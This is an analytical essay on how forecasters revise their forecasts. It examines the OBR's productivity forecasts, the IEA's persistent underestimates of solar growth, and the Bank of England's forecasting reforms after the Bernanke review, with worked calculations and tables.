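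People who made small updates did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. Frequent updaters, by contrast, started out no better than others but improved more over time. The success of small updaters doesn't mean that everyone should move less. When the researchers recalculated each person's forecasts with updates 30% smaller, the final forecasts were up to 4% worse than the originals. With updates 20% to 30% larger, they were 0.3% better than the originals. People who re-entered the same forecast without changing it tended to be less accurate, although the researchers did not find this in every group they checked.

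About an hour of training also improved accuracy. Among other things, it taught people to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. Nobody told them to make small revisions, but their revisions were 12% smaller, probably in part because base rates gave them a better starting point.

Data from the same tournament point the other way on the movement test, where Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could justify. Both findings can be true, because the recalculation by Atanasov and colleagues scored only each person's last forecast, while the movement test counts every change. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer a possible explanation in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, they found that people over-react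 to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. In terms of the formula, people vary K too little with the strength of the evidence.

These findings don't fully apply to an annual energy outlook. Half of the tournament questions closed within 81 days, and much of the news about them came in small pieces. Atanasov and colleagues accept that their results may not hold where large shifts are common. An agency that publishes once a year and discovers a real break in a trend has to make a large revision, because it has had no chance to make several small ones.

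### Explaining a miss away

The formula assumes that the forecaster accepts the observation as evidence, but experts often find reasons not to. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), citing earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes two of the classic defences. An expert whose prediction has failed may say that the event almost happened, or that it will still happen and only the timing was wrong.

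Either defence can be correct. A vote that fails by one seat is weaker evidence against a forecast than a vote that fails by a hundred, and some events do arrive late. But someone who was simply wrong can use the same defences. An expert who says "almost" after every miss is treating all unwelcome observations as noise, which pushes K towards zero, while one who keeps moving the date never has to record a miss.

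Vague language makes a miss hard to identify, since "might happen" can mean a chance of 10% or of 90%, depending on the context. *Forecasting tournaments* proposes having people with opposing views make forecasts precise enough to score. A forecasting body can do something similar alone by stating, with each forecast, how large an error would make it change its method and by what date.

### Britain's missing productivity growth

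The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is the independent body that produces the official forecasts for British government budgets. One of its most important judgements is how fast productivity, or output per hour worked, will grow. That judgement affects its forecasts of wages and tax revenue, and so how much a chancellor can spend.

Productivity grew by about 2% a year before the financial crisis of 2008 and far more slowly afterwards. The OBR, founded in 2010, long forecast a return to near the old rate. This was reasonable at first, because economies had usually recovered from recessions. But a forecast that always puts normal growth a few years away resembles the defence that the timing was off, and each new edition can repeat it without any visible contradiction.

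In November 2017 the OBR gave up much of this assumption and cut its forecast of productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. Leaving aside the pandemic, this was the last big change to its medium-term judgement before 2025, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025). By March 2025 the OBR was forecasting productivity growth of 0.2% that year, 1.1% in 2026 and then 1.3%, according to LSE's *How to cure the UK's low productivity* (2025). In November 2025 it cut the forecast by a further 0.3 percentage points, according to the news report *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025). The new forecast for trend growth is 0.7% in 2026, rising to 1.0% in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*, 2025).

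A simplified calculation suggests when a forecaster in the OBR's position should have revised its forecast. Suppose that in 2010 the forecaster thinks productivity normally grows by 2% a year but gives a 10% chance that the crisis has permanently lowered the rate to 0.5%. Suppose also that annual growth varies around its true rate with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If growth then comes in at 0.5% every year, each year multiplies the odds of a permanent slowdown by about 1.65.

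| Years of 0.5% growth | Chance of a break | Average forecast of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 33% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 79% | 0.8% |

This forecaster lowers the forecast a little every year and has made more than half of the eventual cut by 2015. Someone who initially put the chance of a break at only 1% would not think it more likely than not until the tenth year. So waiting until 2017 was defensible only for a forecaster who was nearly certain at the start that the old rate would return. Growth was in fact bumpier than in this example and the statistics were later revised, which justifies some delay, but not keeping the forecast near the old rate for most of a decade, when even modest doubt in 2010 would have lowered it in stages.

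*Lumpy Forecasts* (2024) documents that professional inflation forecasters also leave their forecasts unchanged for a while and then revise them sharply. It questions the usual assumption that published forecasts match what forecasters believe. An official body may also delay revisions because a new productivity forecast changes the budget arithmetic and a quick reversal would be embarrassing. But while it waits, governments plan their spending around revenue they are unlikely to receive.

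The 2025 cut is harder to judge, mainly because nobody could measure recent productivity well. IPPR's *Navigating in the fog* (2025) reports provisional official figures showing that output per hour fell by 0.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2025. The Resolution Foundation distrusted the official employment data and made its own estimate, which relied heavily on tax records and showed productivity rising by 1.6% over the same period. The two figures differ by 2.4 percentage points, eight times the size of the OBR's cut. With an observation this uncertain, K is close to zero, so the latest data could not have justified a cut or ruled one out.

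IPPR, a think tank, concluded that the OBR had no immediate reason in the data to change its forecast. It noted that the non-provisional figures matched the March forecast exactly and that the Bank of England had just become slightly more optimistic. The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics expected a cut of only 0.1 points a year and warned against becoming "unduly pessimistic", as a forecaster can by over-correcting after a long run of disappointments. The Resolution Foundation's own figure for the latest year was strong, but it still thought a downgrade made sense on a longer view.

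Fifteen years of weak growth contain far more information than one disputed quarter, so they are a better basis for a medium-term forecast. Other forecasters had also reached lower numbers. City AM's *OBR to downgrade growth forecasts ‘in every year’ to 2030* reported that the OBR, before the cut, expected the whole economy to grow by 1.9% in 2026, while leading forecasters in London's financial sector expected between 0.9% and 1.4%. The OBR's new figure was 1.4%, at the top of that range. But if the long record justified the cut, the OBR probably moved late again, because much of that record already existed several years earlier, though the pandemic gave it a better excuse than it had in 2017.

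This time the OBR published its reasoning. *Forecasting productivity* (2025), released with the new forecast, compares Britain's record with its own past and with other countries, and sets out alternative scenarios beside the central path. A reader who thinks a recovery is more likely than the OBR does can at least see how it would change the figures.

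## Resetting the starting point and keeping the trend, in solar power projections

From 2002 to 2020, the IEA raised its solar power projections in edition after edition of the *World Energy Outlook*, and the world kept building more than each new edition projected. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, plotted the pattern in a chart now familiar to many energy analysts. The line for solar capacity actually added each year climbs steeply. Each edition's projection has its own line, and most of these start at the latest actual figure and then run roughly flat.

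pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) calls the projections "inexplicably and wildly wrong". They were wildly wrong, but much of the error has a simple explanation. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, notes that the IEA moved its starting point up every year to match the new data but never seemed to change the trend that followed.

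### Why a fresh starting point did not help

Analysts measure solar capacity, the most power that panels can produce, in gigawatts (GW). Suppose the world added 100 GW last year and that additions then grow by 25% a year. An agency that holds additions flat at the latest level projects 500 GW over the next five years. The actual additions are 125, 156, 195, 244 and 305 GW, or about 1,026 GW in all, so the projection is 51% too low. The agency then updates its starting point each year and keeps the flat trend:

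| Edition | Latest year's additions (GW) | Projected for next five years (GW) | Outturn (GW) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 1,026 | 51% |
| 2 | 125 | 625 | 1,282 | 51% |
| 3 | 156 | 781 | 1,603 | 51% |
| 4 | 195 | 977 | 2,004 | 51% |

The agency raises its projection by 25% every time, but the percentage error never shrinks. Measured in gigawatts, the error nearly doubles between the first edition and the fourth. Like an intercept correction, the new starting point corrects the projection's level without changing its slope.

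Anyone who noticed the pattern could also have predicted each revision from the one before, which is the sign of under-correction that Nordhaus looked for. Correcting half of the slope, by projecting growth of 12.5% a year, would have reduced the five-year shortfall only to 30%.

### The outlooks against what the world built

The 2010 outlook projected about 180 GW of solar installed worldwide by 2024, a level the world reached around the start of 2015. In 2018, when the world was adding roughly 100 GW a year, the main scenario projected that annual additions would decline to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports that figure from the IEA's own count. Annual additions therefore grew by about 29% a year from 2018 to 2025, somewhat faster than in the example above.

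The trade association SolarPower Europe gave a different 2025 figure, 664 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* (2026). Such gaps often arise because some statisticians add up the rated power of the panels (direct current), while others use the lower figure for what a plant can send to the grid (alternating current). De l'Epine (2026), in slides for an IEA research programme on solar power, warns that the two measures still cause confusion in market statistics. But a 10% difference between counts can't explain a sixfold miss.

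In a column for pv magazine, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland summarise their study of all the outlooks published from 1993 to 2022, the longest run of editions checked. The projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those for renewable power, especially solar, were far too low. Even the net-zero scenario in the 2022 edition had annual solar additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040. Additions passed that level in 2025 by SolarPower Europe's count, though the IEA's count for that year was 8% below it.

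The LUT researchers favour energy systems run entirely on renewables, and their own group's scenarios have missed in the other direction, by projecting too much solar. Scenarios the group published in 2017 and 2019 had about 3,500 GW of solar installed by 2025. De l'Epine's figure for the end of that year is 2,900 GW, which is 17% lower. LUT's scenarios described a rapid transition that the researchers thought possible, so like the IEA's, they were not forecasts. They still came much closer than the IEA's main scenarios of the same period.

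### Policy, costs, growth limits and caution

The IEA's main scenario, called the New Policies Scenario until 2019 and the Stated Policies Scenario since, counts policies that governments have enacted or firmly planned. When governments later added more support for solar, the scenario was bound to look low, just as the EIA's main case did each time Congress extended a tax credit.

Policy assumptions made a large difference to the IEA's projections. Koomey shows that in the 2017 outlook, annual solar installations in 2040 were almost twice as high under New Policies as under Current Policies, which let existing measures expire. But Koomey also points out a flaw in the policy explanation. If policy had caused years of rapid growth, keeping those policies should have sustained at least some growth, yet in the IEA's scenario growth stopped almost at once.

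The flat line also conflicts with what researchers knew about costs. Each time cumulative world production of solar panels doubled, the cost per unit fell by 20% to 25%. The world had about 500 GW installed at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would bring the total to 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings, which would cut costs by 40% to 49%. The IEA would have needed to explain why buyers would not want more panels each year at little more than half the price.

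The IEA's assumptions about financing costs were also out of date. Evans (2021), in *'Exceptional new normal'*, reports that the IEA made a major change to them in its 2020 outlook, which significantly raised its expectations for renewables. A solar farm burns no fuel, so most of the cost of its electricity comes from repaying the money spent to build it. If a farm lasts 25 years, an owner who borrows at 8% pays back about 9.4% of the construction cost each year. At 4%, the payment falls to about 6.4%, which makes the electricity roughly a third cheaper with the same panels.

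Like the IEA's projections, the scenarios used in UN climate assessments overstated the cost of solar power and understated its growth, according to two studies described in pv magazine's *Solar may cover 75% of global electricity demand by 2050* (2021). Since separate groups of modellers made the same mistake, causes internal to the IEA can't fully explain it.

Koomey suspects, but has not shown, that the IEA's model also contained fixed limits on how much wind and solar power an electricity grid could take. When he and his colleagues examined the EIA's model, they found three layers of such limits, which held wind power down even when they added high carbon taxes. Lopez and colleagues found that the IEA's model appears to include only large grid-connected batteries and to leave out home batteries and parked electric cars, so it understates how cheaply a power system could store surplus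 solar electricity.

Institutional caution is the hardest explanation to test. Teske's *IEA World Energy Outlook* reviewed the assumptions and biases in two decades of editions. The Energy Watch Group, a campaigning research network, went further and called the solar and wind projections "misleading", according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The LUT study found that the IEA's demand projections were about right, whereas a generally cautious agency should have underestimated most things that grow. The error was concentrated in technologies whose costs were falling fast, which points to how the IEA treated costs and growth. But the agency, which was founded to deal with oil crises, may still have been slow to take a new competitor seriously.

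### The agency's own forecasts

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts, but it weakens that reply by not presenting them all as equally hypothetical. In *World Energy Outlook 2024*, it wrote that the Stated Policies Scenario gives "a sense of the energy sector's direction of travel today", so readers can reasonably plan around that scenario.

The IEA's annual market report on renewables allows a cleaner test. It looks about five years ahead, and the agency calls its main figures forecasts. They cover all renewable power, with solar as the largest part. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, compared three editions' forecasts for the same five years, 2022 to 2026.

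Those years are now almost over, so actual additions can be estimated. The IEA's 2026 market report forecasts almost 4,800 GW of additions in 2026–31, 57% more than in the previous six years, according to EconoTimes' *IEA Forecast Puts Global Renewable Capacity Short of 2030 Goal* (2026). That implies just over 3,000 GW in 2020–25. Evans gives 280 GW for 2020, and the IEA expected a similar amount in 2021. Subtracting those two years and adding the 733 GW that the IEA now expects for 2026 gives roughly 3,200 GW for 2022–26.

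| Edition | Forecast for 2022–26 (GW) | Shortfall against about 3,200 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 | 66% |
| 2021 | 1,496 | 53% |
| 2022 | 1,920 | 40% |

These figures were what the IEA expected over a short period, based on current market data, and they were far too low. The defence that they were only scenarios therefore does not apply.

The IEA had also raised earlier market forecasts. In *IEA boosts renewables forecasts after record year in clean energy*, Cuff reports one upward revision of 13%, which the agency attributed to falling costs and stronger policy. In May 2021 the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar growth that year by over 25%, six months after its previous forecast. The new figure was nearly 40% higher than the May 2020 forecast, which had overestimated the damage from the pandemic.

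### What the IEA changed

The new financing assumptions in the 2020 outlook changed the IEA's method, because they altered how it calculated the cost of solar power in every future year. The May 2021 revision mostly updated the numbers. The IEA raised its forecast for China by 45% because Chinese developers had lined up more unsubsidized projects than it had expected, and its forecast for the United States by more than 20% because it now expected tax credits to continue.

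The December 2022 revision, which the IEA called its "largest ever upward revision" for renewables, was also mostly a number update. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up fossil fuel prices, and governments in Europe, the United States, China and India had adopted new policies. The agency added 424 GW to its forecast for 2022–26, making it 28% higher than a year earlier and 76% higher than two years earlier.

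With hindsight, the revision was still much too small. The 2021 forecast was about 1,700 GW below what actually happened, so the largest revision in the agency's history closed about a quarter of the gap. The IEA couldn't have foreseen all the developments up to 2026, which explains some of the remaining gap. But it had already raised the same figure by 37% the year before, so it had good reason to ask whether the growth rate itself was wrong.

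The market reports also include an accelerated case, which shows how much faster renewables could grow if governments removed obstacles such as slow permits and weak grids. Including this case changed the presentation but not the main forecast. Readers could have used the range between the two cases to judge how far wrong the main forecast might be, but the range was too narrow. By May 2021, the main forecast for wind and solar had passed the accelerated case published in November 2020. The accelerated case in the 2022 edition had 2,950 GW of additions by the end of 2027, and the world will have built more than that by the end of 2026.

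The net-zero scenario, which the IEA introduced in full in 2021, works backwards from a climate goal, so it doesn't show what the agency expects. But it put much higher solar figures into the IEA's publications, and the main scenario, the Stated Policies Scenario, soon approached them. The first net-zero scenario had 4,956 GW of solar in 2030. Two years later, the Stated Policies Scenario had about 4,700 GW for 2030.

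Renewable construction is now on pace to meet a target that once looked remote. The IEA calculated in 2022 that the net-zero path required 3,777 GW of new renewable capacity in 2022–27. If the world adds as much in 2027 as the agency expects for 2026, the total will be about 3,900 GW. Carbon dioxide emissions have not followed the net-zero path, because they also depend on how much coal, oil and gas the world still burns.

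### The cut of October 2025 and the return of Current Policies

Argus Media reports that in October 2025 the IEA cut the renewable capacity it expected in 2025–30 by 248 GW, or 5%, citing changes in policy, regulation and markets, mainly in the United States and China. The IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* describes the outlook as "revised downward slightly". According to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), the agency also cut its projection of renewable electricity in 2030 by almost 850 terawatt-hours, partly because grid operators were switching off more wind and solar plants at times of surplus.

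A month later, the agency brought back the Current Policies Scenario in its annual outlook. Under that scenario, pv magazine reports, annual solar additions stall at around their 2024 level because grids struggle to absorb more. Additions average 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035 across this scenario and Stated Policies, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The world added 605 GW in 2025. The agency's projections of annual additions have risen sixfold since 2018, but each still stays nearly flat over the years it covers.

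The edition was the first since President Trump's government attacked the IEA over its oil forecasts (Thomet and Hours, 2025, *Renewables outpace fossil fuels despite US policy shift*). In July 2025, Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said that the United States would either reform the agency or leave it.

The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that the pressure influenced the decision to publish the scenario, but doesn't prove it. The October market forecast offers a partial check. The IEA cut its renewable forecasts mainly for countries whose rules had changed, though it could have lowered them generally if it had wanted to please Washington. The IEA's *Renewable electricity* shows that the agency raised its forecast for India by almost 10% and its forecast for the European Union slightly.

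The effect of adding the scenario depends on which scenario readers see as the likely future. *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, from the American clean-energy institute RMI, reports that many people were asking this question and that some chose Current Policies.

### The Hormuz crisis and the 2026 editions

In 2026 a war in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil and a similar share of its liquefied natural gas normally pass through the strait. The IEA calls the crisis the "largest energy shock in history". Its executive director, Fatih Birol, told Evans that the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification, as countries tried to depend less on imported fuel.

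The main scenarios in the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published that November, nevertheless changed little from the year before. The IEA put the possible effects of the crisis in a separate case, in which governments respond more strongly and oil and gas use falls more steeply.

In 2022, by contrast, an energy crisis led to the agency's largest upward revision for renewables. The restraint this time is understandable, because the Stated Policies Scenario counts only firm policies and many governments had not yet turned their reactions to the crisis into law. But if a stronger response is likely, the IEA can already expect to raise the scenario in its next editions. A forecaster who gave that response a 50% chance would place the central path halfway between the two cases now. The outlook assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, so readers can't make that adjustment themselves.

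In *Renewables 2026*, a market report released the same month, the IEA expects renewable additions to fall by 11% in 2026, to 733 GW, after more than 20 years of record highs. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) attributes much of the fall to China, where solar installations in the first nine months of the year were almost 55% lower than in the same months of 2025. In June 2025 China had replaced fixed electricity prices for new projects with competitive auctions, which made projects less profitable.

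The IEA cut its forecast for China again in response. Kizhakedath reports the cut as both 13% and nearly 116 GW, but these figures are inconsistent because the agency still expects China to add about 2,520 GW by 2031, and 116 GW is less than 5% of that. Even with the slowdown, the agency expects China to exceed its official 2030 wind and solar target by almost 30%.

Outside China, the outlook is stronger. Birol, quoted in Headwaters Wire's *IEA forecasts almost 4,800 GW of renewable capacity additions through 2031* (2026), says energy security has replaced environmental concern as the main reason renewables are growing. For the first time, the IEA expects developing economies other than China to add as much capacity as the advanced economies.

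For solar alone, the agency forecasts 3.6 TW of additions in 2026–31 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year, almost exactly the amount added in 2025. In the previous edition, it also forecast about 3.6 TW over six years.

### Is there evidence of over-correction?

Renewable additions so far give no sign that the IEA over-corrected and made its recent forecasts too high. The October 2025 forecast had annual additions rising from 683 GW in 2024 to nearly 890 GW in 2030. A straight line between those figures gives about 720 GW in 2025 and 750 GW in 2026, or 1,470 GW over the two years. Actual additions in 2025 and the IEA's estimate for 2026 add up to about 1,530 GW, which is 4% more. However, the IEA's forecast path may not have been straight, and two years are too few to show whether the IEA over-corrected.

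In 2025 the IEA lowered its forecast for China slightly because it expected the new auctions to reduce profits. A year later it had to lower the forecast again. Two downward revisions in a row could mean that the agency is now under-correcting for a slowdown, as it used to under-correct for growth.

The nearly flat path for world solar additions is easier to defend now than in 2018, because the largest market has shrunk sharply and grid connections have become a bottleneck. Headwaters Wire reports that 3,000 GW of advanced renewable and storage projects were waiting for a connection, up 60% in a year. De l'Epine thinks annual solar additions can't reach 1 TW until markets in Africa and Latin America develop, but Lopez and colleagues expect the world to reach that rate between 2025 and 2030. If they are right, the IEA's latest forecast will be too low, like the earlier ones on Hoekstra's chart.

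### Forecasting from the technology's own record

The IEA builds its projections country by country, from policies, costs and grid conditions. Other researchers start from the history of the technology. The best-known tool is the experience curve, which links the cost of a product to the total amount ever made:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting production)^(−b)

The exponent b sets how quickly costs fall. If b is 0.32, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80.

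Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used this relationship to make probabilistic cost forecasts. They treated each year's departure from the curve as partly random and estimated the likely size of future departures from past ones, so their forecasts had ranges that widened over time. They also collected 2,905 projections from energy models of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the actual decline was 15% a year. Over ten years, a decline of 2.6% a year cuts the cost by 23%, while 15% a year cuts it by 80%.

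An experience curve would therefore have exposed the IEA's outdated costs early, but it would not have forecast installations, because the amount built is an input to the curve. Way and colleagues had to specify how quickly the world would build solar plants before they could calculate what the plants would cost. Installations can also fall even when panels are cheap. In China, they fell because auctions lowered what owners could earn, which a curve of production costs doesn't measure.

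A forecaster could extrapolate the growth of installations directly, which would have worked well for most of the past two decades. Starting from 605 GW in 2025, growth of 25% a year gives about 756 GW in 2026 and a total of 8,500 GW installed from 2026 through 2031, more than twice the IEA's figure. But SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall by 8% in 2026, so the extrapolation is likely to fail in its first year. A forecaster who adopted this method now in response to the IEA's record would be over-correcting.

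Jakhmola and colleagues, in *Nature Energy*, use the growth histories of individual countries to make probabilistic projections for wind and solar power worldwide. This helps estimate when growth will slow down, which simple extrapolation ignores. Countries began building solar power at different times, so the experience of early starters is evidence about what may happen in late starters. Using country histories also suits a world total that depends heavily on China, because growth there can slow down while it is still speeding up elsewhere.

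Countries that adopted solar early, such as Germany and Spain, paid much more for their panels, so a method trained on their experience might not predict the very rapid growth that cheap equipment has allowed in Pakistan. Lopez and colleagues describe this growth as a "Solar Blitz."

The historical methods are strongest on the long-run trend, where the IEA failed, but the agency's country analysts have an advantage when the rules change. The analysts knew about China's auctions in 2025 and lowered their forecast before installations fell, though not by enough. The agency could start from a trend based on historical costs and growth, let its analysts adjust it for policies and grids, and publish the size of each adjustment. After a few editions, readers could check whether the adjustments had improved the forecasts.

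## Rebuilding the forecasting process after an outside review, at the Bank of England

After the inflation surge of 2021–22, the Bank of England asked an outsider to examine how it made forecasts, whereas the IEA revised its methods piece by piece, mostly on its own initiative. The Bank later published a detailed test of its own record. In August 2021 it had expected British inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year, then fall back towards its 2% target by the end of 2023. Inflation instead reached 11.1% in October 2022 and averaged 10.8% over the last quarter of that year, 8.2 percentage points above the August 2021 forecast. From 2015 to 2019, the typical error in a one-year-ahead inflation forecast had been 0.6 points.

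### How the Bank made its forecasts

The nine members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee set its main interest rate, Bank Rate. The committee and the Bank's staff built each quarterly forecast in five steps:

1. Staff set the conditioning assumptions, including market expectations for Bank Rate and market prices for energy.
2. For the first two or three quarters, they extrapolated recent data with statistical models.
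3. For the rest of the three years, they used COMPASS, a model of how households, companies and policymakers affect one another. Smaller models covered details such as unemployment.
4. Staff and committee members adjusted the results where they thought the models had missed something. They published the final figures as the committee's "best collective judgement", which usually meant something close to consensus.
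5. They drew a fan chart, a set of shaded bands that spread out around the central forecast. The whole fan should contain the outturn nine times in ten.

The fan chart has had its current form since 1996, according to Aikman and Barwell in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses from economists who follow the Bank. The Bank based the width of the bands on past errors and the committee's judgement, and did not use its economic model to draw them. The committee could make the fan lopsided if it thought inflation was more likely to surprise in one direction.

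The central forecast is hard to interpret because it assumes that interest rates will follow the path markets expect. Suppose it shows inflation at 1.5% in three years. Readers can infer that the committee thinks this path is too high. The forecast is then useful as a signal but poor as a prediction, because the committee will probably not follow the path. In August 2021 markets expected Bank Rate to rise by 0.45 percentage points, but the committee raised it by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023.

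### What Bernanke recommended

In July 2023 the Bank's governing board, the Court, announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, would review the Bank's forecasting in times of high uncertainty. The review came out on 12 April 2024. The Bank of England (2024) groups the review's recommendations under infrastructure, decision-making and communication.

Bernanke found serious problems with the infrastructure. The Bank needed to modernise the software staff used to handle data and to replace or thoroughly overhaul COMPASS. He also wanted models that did not assume the public would always expect inflation to return to target, and that allowed rising prices to push up wages as well as the reverse.

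Bernanke's criticism of how the Bank used judgement applies to any body that publishes regular forecasts. The Bank tended to start each forecast from the previous one and make small changes, a habit he called incrementalism. Suppose a model's inflation forecast is one point too low every quarter, and staff add a point by hand each time. The published forecast looks fine, so nobody repairs the model or notices if the economy has changed. Bernanke wanted staff to identify large errors, especially those that surprises in the inputs could not explain, and to discuss with the committee whether to change an assumption outright.

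| Theme | Recommendation | The Bank's response so far |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Modernise data software | New data platform, begun in early 2023 |
| | Spend more staff time on models | Continuing programme to improve COMPASS |
| | Replace or overhaul COMPASS | Revised version in use since February 2025 |
| | Model expectations, wages, finance, housing, energy and supply in more detail | Better treatment of energy; work on wages and jobs continues |
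| | Review personnel policies | Plan for better incentives and promotion routes for experts |
| Decision-making | Investigate large errors and their causes | *Forecast Evaluation Report*, January 2026 |
| | Add scenarios to the central forecast | More systematic use in committee discussions |
| Communication | Publish some of the scenarios | Several in 2025 and 2026 |
| | Give less prominence to the central forecast | Weaker status for the forecast; none in April 2026 |
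| | Shorten the policy statement and use fewer figures | Short, mostly verbal summaries in 2026 |
| | Abolish fan charts and mean forecasts | Fan charts still published, in a simpler form |
| All | Make changes in phases, infrastructure first | Changes in stages since 2024 |

### What the Bank changed

On the day the review appeared, the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. It defended its old approach, saying it had worked well while shocks were small, and noted that its errors had been similar to those of other central banks. It also agreed that fan charts had not helped the public understand risks, but wanted to consider carefully whether scenarios could replace them.

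The Bank has kept its fan charts. In the July 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), their width is based only on forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic. The committee now uses scenarios, instead of tilting the fan, to show which way it thinks the risks lie. Basing the width on past errors is close to the method Kaack and colleagues tested on American energy projections. The new approach is arguably better than what Bernanke proposed, because the bands now come from the Bank's record and anyone can check them later.

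The change in the forecast's status matters more. The central forecast used to be the committee's best collective judgement, but by January 2026 that had changed. Staff now propose a central projection, and a majority of the committee has to agree that it is a "reasonable" baseline. Many outside economists had wanted the Bank to go further and make staff responsible for the forecast, as happens at other central banks. Bernanke had made no recommendation on this, and the Bank chose a compromise between committee and staff responsibility.

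The new wording reflects disagreement more accurately, because nine people rarely share one view of the economy. But it also makes members harder to hold accountable for forecast errors, because a reasonable figure can turn out to be far from the truth, and members who voted for it need not have expected it. The February 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) makes the baseline conditional as well, describing it as what the majority thinks will happen if two risks, persistent inflation and weak demand, do not materialise to any meaningful degree.

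### The Bank tests its own record

The *Forecast Evaluation Report* was the Bank's main answer to the recommendation on errors. Staff evaluated forecasts of inflation, economic growth, wages and unemployment published between February 2015 and August 2025. They also released the code and data so that outsiders could repeat the tests.

Accuracy was measured by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which shows the size of a typical miss and gives extra weight to large ones. For forecasts of inflation one year ahead, it rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25.

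They then compared the Bank's forecasts with four alternatives: a simple model that extrapolates each variable from its own past, a larger statistical model that links 20 variables, COMPASS without any human judgement, and the average of outside forecasts. The table divides each alternative's typical error by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank did better.

| Alternative | Inflation: 1, 2 and 3 years ahead | Unemployment: 1, 2 and 3 years ahead |
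|---|---|---|
| Simple extrapolation | 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.8, 1.2, 1.3 |
| Larger statistical model | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | – |
| COMPASS alone | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | – |
| Outside forecasters | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 |

The Bank of England concludes that none of these alternatives would have outperformed its own forecasts over the decade. This is broadly right, though simple extrapolation predicted unemployment better up to a year ahead. The Bank attributes part of its larger unemployment errors to the government's repeated extensions of its pandemic wage subsidy, which the forecasts had assumed would end on schedule. The EIA had the same problem when American tax credits were extended past their scheduled end.

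The bias test measures the average signed error. Inflation forecasts had almost no bias before the pandemic, but over the whole period inflation averaged 1.6 points above the two-year-ahead forecasts. The Bank's wage growth forecasts were too high before the pandemic and far too low afterwards, so a fixed correction would have made later forecasts worse, as it would have for the EIA's wind and solar projections.

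Staff used several tests of the forecasts' efficiency. The unemployment and growth forecasts failed one of them, Nordhaus's check on successive revisions. The inflation forecasts passed every test but one, at the three-year horizon.

Unemployment is the clearest case of under-correction in the Bank's record. An internal evaluation in 2015 found that the Bank's unemployment forecasts were too high. They stayed too high on average for the next decade, and in the 2015–19 sample the three-year-ahead forecasts overshot by one percentage point. The Bank can't blame this error on an unforeseeable shock, because it had published its finding. Since late 2024, however, unemployment has been higher than forecast, so a correction based on the ten-year average would now come too late.

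### Where the 8.2 points came from

Like the water board, the Bank broke down its peak inflation error. In the third quarter of 2022, wholesale gas cost more than four times what the August 2021 forecast had assumed. When staff replaced the assumed energy prices with actual ones, the error fell by about 4 percentage points.

| Source | Approximate size (percentage points) | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
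| Energy prices | 4 | Mostly input |
| Higher export prices worldwide, with their usual effect on British prices | 1 | Input, forecast by the Bank's own staff |
| A stronger effect of those export prices than usual | 2 | Model |
| Everything else | 1 | Unexplained |

The third row, which the Bank describes as a global factor, also reflects an error in the Bank's models. The prices came from abroad, but the models underestimated how much and how fast they would affect Britain. Staff calculated the energy figure using the version of COMPASS that they had rebuilt after the surge to handle energy better, so the 4 points may include some of the old model's faults as well as the effect of wrong price assumptions. Interest rates were higher than the forecast had assumed, which offset a little of the total error.

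Energy prices explain much less of the later forecast errors. Wholesale energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed in the forecasts it made between November 2021 and August 2022, which should have pushed inflation below forecast. Yet inflation was nearly 2 percentage points higher, on average, than the two-year-ahead forecasts published since August 2021, and wage growth was nearly 3 points higher.

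The most likely cause is second-round effects, in which workers ask for higher pay to make up for higher prices, and companies raise prices again to cover the pay. In a model that Bernanke developed with the economist Olivier Blanchard, adapted to Britain, these effects account for nearly 1 percentage point of inflation in late 2023. The committee had seen the danger and raised its forecasts by hand to allow for it, which reduced the errors, but not by enough.

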